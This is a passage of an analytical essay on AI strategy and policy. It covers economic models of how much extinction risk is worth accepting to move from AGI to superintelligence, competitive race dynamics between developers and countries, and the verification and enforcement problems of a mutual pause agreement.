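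## What a developer without rivals gains by going on

In Gan's model, developers slow down because a regulator makes them. Suppose instead that one developer, which might be a company, a government or an international body, has AGI, has no rivals, and is free to decide whether to build superintelligence. AGI is already making people richer and perhaps healthier, so they have less to gain from superintelligence and more to lose if it goes wrong. But if the developer waits, people will keep dying in the meantime, and AGI itself might be dangerous enough to make waiting risky.

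### Getting richer

The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for an AI that makes them richer. The answer depends mostly on how fast extra money loses its value as people get more of it. In one of his cases, the well-being of someone who consumes c times today's American average is

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

where death counts as zero. Jones sets the 7 so that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average American consumes in a year. However rich people get, their well-being never goes above 7.

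Suppose AGI makes everyone ten times richer, and superintelligence would make them ten times richer again. AGI raises well-being from 6 to 6.9, and superintelligence would raise it to 6.99. By this formula, people should accept a risk of up to 1 − 6/6.9, or 13 percent, to get AGI, but only 1 − 6.9/6.99, or 1.3 percent, to go on to superintelligence. The second figure is lower mainly because the gain is a tenth as large, though people also have slightly more to lose.

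If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption instead, each tenfold increase adds the same amount. The highest risk worth taking then falls only from 28 percent to 22 percent. A commenter in the online discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* objected that the cautious answer is more or less built in, because people who don't care much about enormously good futures won't risk much to reach them. That is true, but the model shows how much the answer depends on how well-being is assumed to rise with consumption, and economists often assume that extra money quickly becomes less valuable as people get richer.

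Jones also considers an AI that makes the economy grow 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year. If well-being follows the first formula, people should run it for 4.5 years and then shut it down. With the logarithm, they should run it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. The growth rate and the annual risk stay constant in both cases, so people stop because they have become rich enough that staying alive matters more to them than further growth.

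### Safety as a luxury

Economists call something a luxury if people spend a growing share of their income on it as they get richer. Americans have spent a rising share of their resources on health for decades, and *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) argues that this is a rational response to rising incomes. *Life and Growth* (Jones, 2016) extends the idea to technologies that threaten lives. The value of life may rise faster than consumption, and a rich society may then want much slower growth than it could have.

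Aschenbrenner's original 2020 version of his paper with Trammell applies similar reasoning to extinction. In it, risk first rises and then falls as societies develop. They pass through a "time of perils," when they can already build things that might destroy them but are still too poor to spend enough on safety. Faster growth raises the risk at first but improves the odds of survival in the long run by getting societies through this period sooner.

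The reason for hurrying is that people are too poor to pay for safety, and AGI may already have solved that problem. If it has, the argument supports getting to AGI quickly much better than it supports going on to superintelligence.

The discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's objection that the model treats policy on extinction as one collective decision by the whole world. Even a company without rivals has different interests from the world as a whole, because it would keep much of the profit from superintelligence, while nearly all the deaths in a catastrophe would be other people's. It might therefore accept a risk that everyone else, having grown rich from AGI, would refuse.

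### Longer lives

Extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra money does. If Jones' AI does nothing but raise growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, the highest risk worth taking is 4.9 percent under the first formula for well-being. If it also halves the death rate, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, the figure rises to 29 percent. Replacing fast growth with unlimited wealth raises it only to 30 percent.

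Jones does not separate AGI from superintelligence, but the same calculation works for two steps. The table assumes that AGI has just arrived and that superintelligence would bring unlimited wealth.

| What AGI already provides | What superintelligence would do to the death rate | Highest risk worth taking to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | Halve it | 27% |
| Fast growth and half the death rate | Nothing more | 1.9% |
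| Fast growth and half the death rate | Halve it again | 18% |

After ten years of fast growth, the 1.9 percent falls to 0.7 percent, but the 18 percent falls only to 17 percent. So a longer interval greatly weakens the desire for superintelligence if AGI has already done most of what medicine can do, but only slightly if superintelligence could still make people live much longer.

Modest medical progress from AGI would do little to weaken the case for going on to superintelligence. When Bostrom compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, doubling the 40 years that people have left to live lowers the highest risk worth taking only from 97 percent to 94 percent. AGI would have to extend those 40 years to 700 to lower it to 50 percent.

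Caring more about later generations can also justify taking more risk. When Jones gives the future more weight, the highest acceptable risk for an AI that brings unlimited wealth and halves the death rate rises from 30 percent to 91 percent, because everyone born later would live longer too. But Jones is comparing using the AI now with never using it. If the developer waited 50 years and then succeeded, only the people who died in the meantime would miss out. Jones notes that it may be best to delay while the risk can still be lowered.

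### How death rates change the best pause

Bostrom's two-phase model does allow for waiting, and he uses it to test what happens if the death rate changes when AGI arrives. The table gives the best pause length, assuming that AGI exists today and that safety research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk per year once the rapid early progress ends.

| Yearly death rate during the pause | Discount rate | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
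|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/40, as before | 3% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 1/1,400 | 3% | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18 years |
| 1/1,400 | 1.5% | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |
| 1/20 | 3% | 2.9 months | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

In the second row, AGI has already brought the death rate to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence. He says this makes the best pause longer, "but not dramatically so." That is true in most of his scenarios, especially those in which AGI is still 10 or 20 years away. But when AGI exists today and the starting risk is 50 percent, the pause becomes almost five times as long.

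Nearly abolishing death has a limited effect because people in the model are also impatient. Each year of waiting reduces the value of a successful launch by roughly the death rate plus the discount rate, which is 2.5 + 3 = 5.5 percent. When the death rate falls to 0.07 percent, the yearly loss is still 3.07 percent. If the discount rate is also lowered to 1.5 percent, the loss drops to 1.57 percent, and waiting for decades becomes acceptable.

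People might also be willing to wait once they can see that better medicine is coming. In Bostrom's example, they become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90 percent within five years. They might then prefer to launch in 50 years, since that wait would carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than 10 years does now.

Some readers thought this undid much of the case for haste. One complained that Bostrom models the speed of safety research in great detail but never estimates the chance that medicine will extend lives substantially in the next 20 to 40 years without superintelligence. The complaint is fair, because Bostrom admits that effective anti-aging treatments could delay the best launch date considerably. He replied that longevity medicine has progressed slowly, though AI might speed it up even before superintelligence. He also agreed that if people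 could somehow become "both individually and collectively safe," concern for people alive today would favor a much slower pace.

He doubts that AGI would cut deaths quickly. Many treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then need more time to reach enough people to change the world's death rate. If the death rate does change suddenly around the time of AGI, he thinks it is more likely to rise. AI systems could help people make new bioweapons, allow enormous swarms of armed drones, or raise the stakes between countries until a major war breaks out.

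The last row of the table doubles the death rate to represent such dangers. This is an extreme assumption, because losing an extra 2.5 percent of the world's population each year would mean about 200 million more deaths a year, far more than the Second World War caused in total. Yet at a starting risk of 50 percent, the best pause is still 1.3 years. Smaller dangers therefore give little reason to hurry, unless they carry some chance of killing everyone. And hurrying helps only if superintelligence would end the dangers that AGI has created.

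### When the prize is much larger

AGI might make life better without making it much longer. In Bostrom's timing model with discounting, the best wait depends on how much better life would be after superintelligence than before it. If AGI has already doubled the quality of life, superintelligence would make life longer but no better. With a starting risk of 50 percent and 10 percent of it removed per year, the best wait is 11.3 years, compared with 6.7 if superintelligence were to bring the doubling instead.

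On the other hand, superintelligence might offer far more than AGI could. If life after it would be ten times as good, the best wait falls to 4.1 years. But the best wait never falls below 3.6 years, even if that life would be infinitely good, because a better future makes it more important to launch safely as well as early. People who already expect a very good future should therefore hardly change when they want to launch if they learn that it would be even better.

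A company would also consider its profits. Revenue from AGI could pay for the research and chips needed to build superintelligence, so the company would not have to persuade investors to take the risk. But that revenue also reduces how much the company gains by going on. If it earns $1 trillion a year from AGI and would earn $1.5 trillion from superintelligence, the new system adds only half a trillion, because customers would stop paying for the old one. Economists call this the replacement effect. Training the successor also uses chips that could otherwise serve paying customers.

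Some motives may not weaken as people get richer. Bostrom mentions that people might want to speed up AGI for glory or influence. The head of a company with no rivals might have all the money they could use and still want to be the one who built superintelligence.

### Who wants to hurry

People with different life expectancies would want different launch dates. Someone with ten years left on average loses about 10 percent of their chance of living to the launch with each year of delay, while someone with 60 years left loses less than 2 percent. Suppose again that the starting risk is 50 percent and research removes 10 percent of it per year. Under Bostrom's basic formula, which counts only years of life, the best wait is about four months for the first person and almost 13 years for the second. The real gap is probably wider, because the formula assumes that people's death rates never change,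 but most young people are unlikely to die for decades.

Poverty has a similar effect. Under Jones' first formula, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone living on half the American average, and 13 years of consumption to someone living on twice the average. If AI made both of them 10 percent richer each year, the poorer person should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4 percent, and the richer person about 0.8 percent. This assumes that the poorer person gets the 10 percent.

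Many philosophers think that benefits to the worst-off should count for more. Bostrom argues that this would favor an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often cannot wait for better odds. He rejects the opposing view that a person who has reached about 70 has had a full life, so policy should mainly protect the young from dying early, which would favor a much later launch. One of his reasons is that extra years after superintelligence would not come with the illnesses of old age. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

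People's concern for their parents and children softens the divisions, and Bostrom thinks the effects of this concern on the best date roughly cancel out. But AGI could widen the divisions if the medicine it made possible reached rich people first. They would then have even less reason to gamble on superintelligence, and they would probably have the most influence over the decision.

### Putting it off forever

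If the people in charge are always comfortable, they may never choose to launch. One reader asked whether Bostrom's approach would ever lead to a launch. If it yields a three-year wait today, it might yield another three-year wait next year, and so on.

In the basic model, the best launch date stays the same as long as safety research keeps reducing risk at the same rate, because each year of research shortens the remaining wait by a year. But the date moves later if people's lives become safer. With a starting risk of 50 percent and 10 percent of the remaining risk removed each year, the best wait is 9.4 years, which lowers the risk to 19 percent. If AGI's medicine has halved the death rate by then, it is best to wait another 5.9 years, until the risk is 10 percent. If the death rate has halved again by that point, the best additional wait is 6.7 years. Each of these delays is reasonable,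 since people get a safer launch and give up less by waiting for it.

Bostrom is more worried about delays that nobody would have chosen in advance. People often care far more about what happens today than about what happens later. He compares them to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. Ordinary impatience would explain this only if the swimmer discounted the future by something like 50 percent per minute. Similarly, a leader might sincerely plan to launch in ten years, then decide to postpone it when the day comes.

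The same thing could happen even if every leader were consistent. Suppose the people who decide are always healthy and middle-aged, and always prefer to wait a few decades. By the time the date arrives, they have grown old and might want to go ahead, but a new group of healthy, middle-aged people is in charge. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, so he worries about it most when the decision belongs to a single dominant developer or an international body with broad freedom to set the date.

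## How rivalry changes the incentive to go on

If a developer with rivals puts off superintelligence for ten years, someone else may build it in two and take most of the rewards. If that system goes wrong, the catastrophe hits everyone, including the developer who waited. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan notes that the standard theory of investment predicts that investors will delay when an outcome is extremely uncertain. The United States and China are instead speeding up, while acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan models their behavior as a game of pre-emption, in which each side moves early because the other might move first.

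### An early model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give a simple model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in a journal in 2016). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

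A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's skill, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It will stay behind as long as s(1− e) is at least s − Δ, so the leader can afford a safety level of up to

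s = Δ/e

The leader can therefore trade its advantage for safety. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses 20 percent safety and runs an 80 percent risk of disaster. Halving the lead reduces safety to 10 percent, while halving the enmity instead raises it to 40 percent.

If skill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average risk is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. With two teams, the risk would be 50 percent if neither knew anyone's skill, including its own. Risk is higher when the teams know each other's skill because a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut its precautions.

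### A prize for one and a danger for all

The teams in this model choose once, so it cannot show how competition affects the length of the interval. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competition to the takeoff model behind *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Three companies race from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI, and each chooses what share of its compute to put into capability research. Safety research always gets 5 percent of the compute, and the rest serves customers.

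A company that finishes after T months expects

chance of no catastrophe × e^(−rT) × (B + Π × p)

B is what any surviving company is worth, Π is an extra prize for commercial leadership, and p is the chance of winning that prize. The discount rate r is 0.25 percent a month. A catastrophe caused by any of the companies leaves all three with nothing. Finishing early improves a company's odds of winning the prize. A company one year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other has a 55 percent chance.

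If one company finishes a month later, discounting lowers its expected payoff by 0.25 percent, and its weaker chance at the prize lowers it by another 2.5 percent. The delay makes its own system safer, but that system accounts for only a third of the total danger. Delaying alone is therefore worthwhile only if a month's delay by all three companies would cut the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. If all three delayed together, their chances at the prize wouldn't change, and they would gain from any cut above 0.0025. The threshold is thus 33 times as high for a company acting alone.

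| | Share of compute for capability research | Months to the endpoint | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| One rule for all three, set to maximize their joint payoff | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| The same, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
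| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |

The first row is an input because Gan kept the earlier scenario's 18 months, 75 percent risk and 50 percent research share, then made the contest strong enough for companies to choose that share. The model therefore can't be evidence that real companies race this hard. If they do, it suggests that impatience isn't the main reason, because companies in the model would put almost nothing into capability research without a prize for speed.

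The prize and the shared danger reinforce each other. If each company took into account all the harm its research might do to the industry but still competed for the prize, the risk would be 33 percent. The prize accounts for 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which the prize and the shared danger can be removed. With a starting risk of 25 percent instead of 75, the prize's share falls to 44 percent, and the common rule lowers the risk to about 4 percent.

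One company can do little to reduce the risk by itself. If it cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the level that would be best for all companies jointly, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This reduction is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to every company.

In the table, each company races harder as more companies join, although Gan shows that this can reverse if each new company adds its own danger to the total instead of sharing a fixed amount. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that a more divided industry shifts resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Racing can still make sense for each firm because staying out would not protect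 it from the others' mistakes.

### Why the pressure might rise

Gan's companies choose one research share for the whole period, so the model can't show how pressure changes during it, but it does show how they respond to a shorter period. Here, a one-month head start is worth the same and the risk at a 50 percent research share is 75 percent, regardless of the period's length.

| Length at a 50 percent research share | Share the companies choose | Actual length | Risk |
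|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 95% | 7 months | 77% |
| 12 months | 95% | 9.4 months | 79% |
| 18 months | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 24 months | 37% | 26 months | 70% |
| 36 months | 33% | 39 months | 66% |

Companies race harder when the interval is short, which shortens it further, though only by a fairly small amount. This assumes that a quick takeoff and a slow one carry the same total danger. Each month of a quick takeoff is then more dangerous, so a company reduces its exposure more by hurrying.

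It might be much larger if a month's head start were worth more in a fast takeoff. Toby Ord, who favored a slow takeoff in 2014, has given a reason to expect that. When progress is steady, a company that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. When progress bends sharply upward, the first company to reach the bend may become many years ahead in effect. The argument needs three premises:

1. Progress accelerates once AI does most of the research.
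2. A rival accelerates only when its own AI reaches that point.
3. The prize depends on how much better the leader's AI is.

In the earlier example, superintelligence is ten years of progress at the old pace beyond AGI, and research speed starts at twice the old pace and doubles every six months. Suppose a rival is six months behind. When the leader reaches AGI, the gap is half a year of progress at the old pace. It grows to 1.4 years after six months, 2.9 after a year and 5.8 after a year and a half. By then the leader has superintelligence and the rival is less than halfway there. The rival is still only six months behind on the calendar, so the larger gap matters only if the leader can do something decisive in those six months.

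The benefit of leading in AI might even grow faster than the lead itself. A commentary from LawAI, a think tank on AI and law, considers the possibility that AI 5 percent better than an opponent's gives roughly a 5 percent advantage, while AI 10 percent better gives a 20 percent advantage. The commentary still describes breakneck competition as extremely dangerous.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to doubt the second and third premises. Followers can train their models on a leader's outputs or steal the leader's model, and AI companies cannot yet prevent a capable state from stealing one. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, and robotics has progressed slowly. A country might therefore need AI far ahead of its rival's and plenty of time to build things with it before it could dominate anyone.

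### Why the pressure might fall

Being first is worth little if the winner loses control of what it has built. If this danger becomes obvious during the interval, developers might become less eager to win. For that to happen, they would have to believe the danger applies to their own systems as well as their rivals', and expect others to hold back if they held back themselves.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, works out how much danger is enough. Two sides choose whether to build superintelligence. Winning is worth W, losing costs W, and a catastrophe costs D to both. If p is the chance that the winner loses control, then building while the other side pauses is worth (1 − p)W − pD. Pausing together is worth zero, so neither side wants to break a mutual pause if

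p > W/(W + D)

The threshold is 10 percent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent if the two are equally large. A reader objected that the benefit of winning might exceed the harm of a catastrophe, since the winner could shape the entire future. The threshold would then be above 50 percent.

Above the threshold, the race becomes a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating, but only if all the others cooperate too. Each side still prefers to build if the other will. Fear can therefore make a mutual pause stable without bringing one about.

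The same formula shows how the two arguments about pressure interact. If self-improvement doubles W while D stays the same, the 10 percent threshold rises to 18 percent, and developers who thought the risk was 15 percent would want to build again. Safety research could also make them want to build, by lowering p. A pause that cut the risk from 15 percent to 5 would remove both sides' reason for keeping to it, although the remaining risk would still be large.

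Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies watch each other and change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises at a steady fraction, g, of the companies' top speed. Catastrophe is possible only while the more advanced company is above the threshold. At top speed, a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, there are two cutoffs:

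- Below **(1 − g)(α − β)**, companies that start level at the threshold cannot sustain permanent pacing, because each gains by racing.
- Above **(1 − g)α**, racing at top speed in all circumstances is no longer an equilibrium, while pacing is.

When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, either outcome is possible. If α is 2 percent a month, β is 1 percent and companies that stay safe advance at half of top speed, the cutoffs are hazards of 0.5 and 1 percent a month. The lower cutoff is the profit growth the companies give up when both stay safe. The higher cutoff is the profit growth a company gives up by slowing down when its rival does not.

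In this model, a high hazard does not always make the leader pause. A leader slightly above the threshold may pause until its rival or safety research catches up. But if safety is far behind, the leader keeps racing, because the wait would be long and its existing system would stay dangerous in the meantime. Developers who recognize the danger late in the interval may therefore decide it is too late to stop.

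Secrecy also makes restraint harder, because a company that hides its new systems can build a lead before its rival responds. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, ignorance reduced the danger, but the teams could not respond to one another.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a company that stays within the safe limit can then grow faster. In Gan's model, more productive safety research makes companies speed up. If the safety yield rose by a quarter and companies kept their research share at 50 percent, the risk would fall from 75 percent to 63 percent. Instead, they raise that share to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Safety progress can therefore weaken the incentive to race by letting restrained companies grow faster, or strengthen it by making speed less dangerous.

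### Spending a lead

A front-runner can stop or slow down for about as long as its lead lasts and still be first. The AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that American AI was four to eight months ahead of Chinese AI in raw capability. It thought China would take longer than that, about a year, to catch up if the United States stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and using American algorithms, and a leader that stops publishing better systems gives its followers less to copy.

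Under Bostrom's illustrative rates for the safety windfall, one month of safety research lowers a 40 percent risk at AGI to 36 percent, six months lower it to 26 percent and a full year lowers it to 23 percent. A company only a few weeks ahead can therefore use its lead to reduce the risk very little, even when safety research is at its most productive.

American companies also compete with one another, so the country's lead over China doesn't give any one company time to pause. A company that stopped for a year would probably fall behind another American company long before it fell behind a Chinese one. The AI Futures Project therefore wants the government to slow all the American companies at once, and to let them speed up again if China is about to overtake them.

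A month spent early normally can't be used later, but the group points out an exception. If companies go at full speed with poor security, China may steal very capable models almost as soon as American companies build them. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when AI becomes superhuman.

Anthropic argued in 2026 that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by enforcing export controls on chips and preventing Chinese companies from copying American models. It also thought such a lead would help engage Chinese experts on safety. A lead that long would allow much more time for safety work, if whoever held it were willing to use the time that way.

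Ord's argument suggests that a leader's willingness to slow down may fade. In the earlier example, a leader that uses up its six-month lead as soon as it reaches AGI gives up half a year of progress at the old pace. If it waits a year first, it gives up almost three years of such progress. The AI Futures Project believes that slowing down matters most late in takeoff, which is also when a leader would lose the most by doing it.

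### Whether racing defeats itself

According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the case for a country to race depends on four assumptions: that developers can build AGI soon, that whoever controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate the world), that the country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is already racing or soon will be.

Supporters of racing often fear that China would use a lead in AI to abolish free elections and spread totalitarian control permanently. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind." If he is right, a country that slows down for safety could lose what it was trying to protect, even if its rival's AI worked as intended.

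*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a country could race and still lose, that the race could cause a war, and that people could lose control of AI. War becomes more likely partly because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they can count missiles, so both sides may think they would win. A country that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage also has a strong reason to sabotage or attack it first, and that reason grows stronger as the rival gets closer to winning.

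Some experts doubt that AI could neutralize nuclear weapons. James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. That weakens the case for racing, because losing would be less disastrous. But leaders who wrongly believed they had a decisive advantage might still attack.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare the choices in a table of payoffs. They lower the payoff for a mutual race because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage.

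| | According to the case for racing | After their objections |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true only in the strict sense, because by their numbers a country never does worse by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 either way, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The table alone therefore still slightly favors racing. They mention that extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory, which would change the numbers.

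The argument works better when it accounts for how one country's choice affects the other's. If racing makes a rival certain to race, a country's expected payoff from racing is 1. Holding back then has a higher expected payoff as long as it reduces the rival's chance of racing to less than two thirds. Only the order of the payoffs is meant to matter, so the exact threshold means little, but the case against racing does depend on restraint making the rival less likely to race.

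An American slowdown would have more influence on a rival that has not yet decided to race. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in November 2025 that China was willing to stay one or two years behind in AI models and hoped to win by putting them into robots, drones and other machines sooner. It argued that China could tolerate the gap because its leaders didn't really believe in recursive self-improvement or superintelligence. If they come to believe in both, the gap will look far more dangerous to them, and they might then see an American slowdown as either a relief or their best chance to catch up.

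## Whether agreements to lengthen the interval get easier or harder

If China responded to an American slowdown by slowing down too, both countries could wait much longer than either could alone. But each would have to trust the other for as long as the pause lasted. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models a mutual pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. In the model, the agreement gets harder to sustain every month, even if neither country breaks it.

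### Why a mutual pause weakens

Both countries stop improving their AI and continue their safety research, so the gap between them stays the same, but their compute keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumed capability research on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it resumed a year into the pause, it would have four times as much compute and would need only 8.6 months. After two years, it would need 5.7 months. The leader would have to discover the cheating and restart its own research within that time.

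To work out when cheating pays, Gan gives each outcome a value. A country gets 2.5 if both sides pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1 if both race, and 0.6 if it keeps waiting while its rival advances. If the leader discovers the cheating in time, it restarts, and the cheater gets only the value of a race. With a chance q of discovery, cheating is worth

3.2 × (1 − q) + 1 × q

which falls to 2.5 when q is 32 percent. Inspectors therefore don't have to be very good to deter cheating, although a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

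As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to look harder to keep the chance of discovery at 32 percent. In Gan's example, each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, but would lose 0.86 to inspections at the start of the pause. At later reviews, the loss would be 1.2 after one year, 1.46 after 18 months and 1.8 after two years. The loss would exceed the gain after 18.9 months, so the agreement would no longer be worthwhile.

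Gan chose these values for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, near the end of the planned 36-month pause. If they cost twice as much, the countries will not agree to pause. If the leader needs two months to restart its research after discovering cheating, the limit falls to 10.9 months.

These differences matter because longer pauses are much safer in the model. Racing carries an 80 percent chance of global catastrophe. A mutual pause of 12 months reduces that to 27 percent, one of 24 months to 7 percent, and one of 36 months to 2.3 percent. But Gan assumes that the first country to reach top-expert-dominating AI also ends the danger from the other country's systems. If the follower's development stays dangerous until it also reaches that level, a 24-month pause still leaves a 79 percent risk of catastrophe.

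### Safety research and a slower takeoff

In the main example, the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. An agreement could require the follower to match the leader and have inspectors check that it does. Over a 36-month pause, this would lower the risk of catastrophe from 2.3 to 1.6 percent, a cut of about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the risk that the two governments expect if they cooperate. This makes pausing more valuable, so each country is less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for inspections. The limit rises from 18.9 months to 25.5. Safety progress can therefore help lengthen the interval, just as a longer interval can help safety progress.

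Gan also doubles the time that takeoff would last at full speed, from 18 months to 36, which raises the limit only from 18.9 months to 19.1. The result follows partly from Gan's setup, because Gan assumes that the follower starts 12 months from catching up in both cases, and growing compute shortens that time at nearly the same rate.

A slower takeoff makes the safety requirement more important. Without the requirement, a 36-month pause leaves a risk of 10.3 percent, most of it from the follower's AI. With it, the risk is 1.5 percent and the agreement can last until month 31.7, the latest month the model covers for a pause of that length. If the planned pause also doubles to 72 months, the agreement can last at most 27.8 months. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, would have the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040.

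### When the rivals are closer

An agreement is harder to sustain between countries with similar resources. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the original cost of inspections.

The main example assumes that the follower does only as much of its own research as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow, and copies the rest. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times as much compute as China, which would give China 11 percent of the leader's compute. If China used its chips as well as the leader does, its own research would run at a third of the leader's speed under Gan's square-root rule. By Gan's figures, the limit would then be between 2.5 and 8 months.

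Parrack draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same ratio. As AI does more of the research, compute will matter more than a few months' lead, so the United States can risk slowing down. Both conclusions could be right, because nine times as much compute may be enough to recover from a slowdown while leaving too little time to detect cheating.

Gan's model may also exaggerate the temptation to cheat. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches top-expert-dominating AI first. The follower benefits from cheating only if it can do something valuable with its temporary lead.

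The limit exists because compute keeps growing. If an agreement also froze the compute available for research, the catch-up time would stop falling. The freeze would also leave less unused compute, which the AI Futures Project calls "dry tinder" because it could fuel a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. Slower chip growth should also slow AI progress directly. In the simple model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can do. That model excludes a software-only intelligence explosion.

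### Whether to wait for more support

Governments may become more willing to agree as the danger becomes clearer. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* suggests that political will might change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects that governments will eventually try to slow AI, perhaps because harmful incidents keep happening. AI could also make inspections more acceptable, since an AI auditor's memory could be wiped after it reads a company's secrets.

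In Gan's model, however, greater fear can undermine an agreement. If the governments expect a race to carry the scenario's full 80 percent risk, a leader that discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart is then not believable, so inspections do not deter cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough for the threat to work, and the agreement can hold until month 10.4. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the threat works from the beginning, but the countries gain so little by pausing that they would barely start. This problem might be smaller if they had another way to punish cheating, such as sanctions.

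Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because the means of enforcement may disappear. The agreement they propose would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. No one could keep computing power outside monitored facilities if it exceeded that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors can enforce these limits as long as frontier AI needs thousands of expensive chips from a few suppliers.

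Better algorithms gradually weaken limits on compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. A system that takes 10^26 operations to train today would then take only 10^24 a little over four years from now. Governments that waited would need a lower threshold and would have to inspect many more people, so Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research as well as large training runs. They also warn that chips may spread, new suppliers may appear, and AI may begin improving itself too quickly for negotiators to keep up.

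An accident could increase political support for an agreement within weeks, but governments can't make people forget a cheap way to train dangerous AI. This is a reason to build the inspection system before there is enough support to use it. The AI Futures Project notes that companies expecting a pause could generate and stockpile training data, which is another reason to prepare early. It also notes that people could keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently during the pause.

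### How much time each limit would buy

Governments and companies could start with limits much weaker than a halt. The AI Futures Project has estimated how much several such limits would delay AI if developers otherwise went at full speed, though its central estimates have wide uncertainty.

| Limit | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
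| 14-day wait before using each new model in AI research | 2 weeks for a Superhuman AI Researcher, 4 weeks for top-expert-dominating AI |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months for a Superhuman AI Researcher, 3.5 to 5 months for top-expert-dominating AI |
| 15 percent cap on compute for capability research, from January 2027 | About a year for the intelligence explosion |

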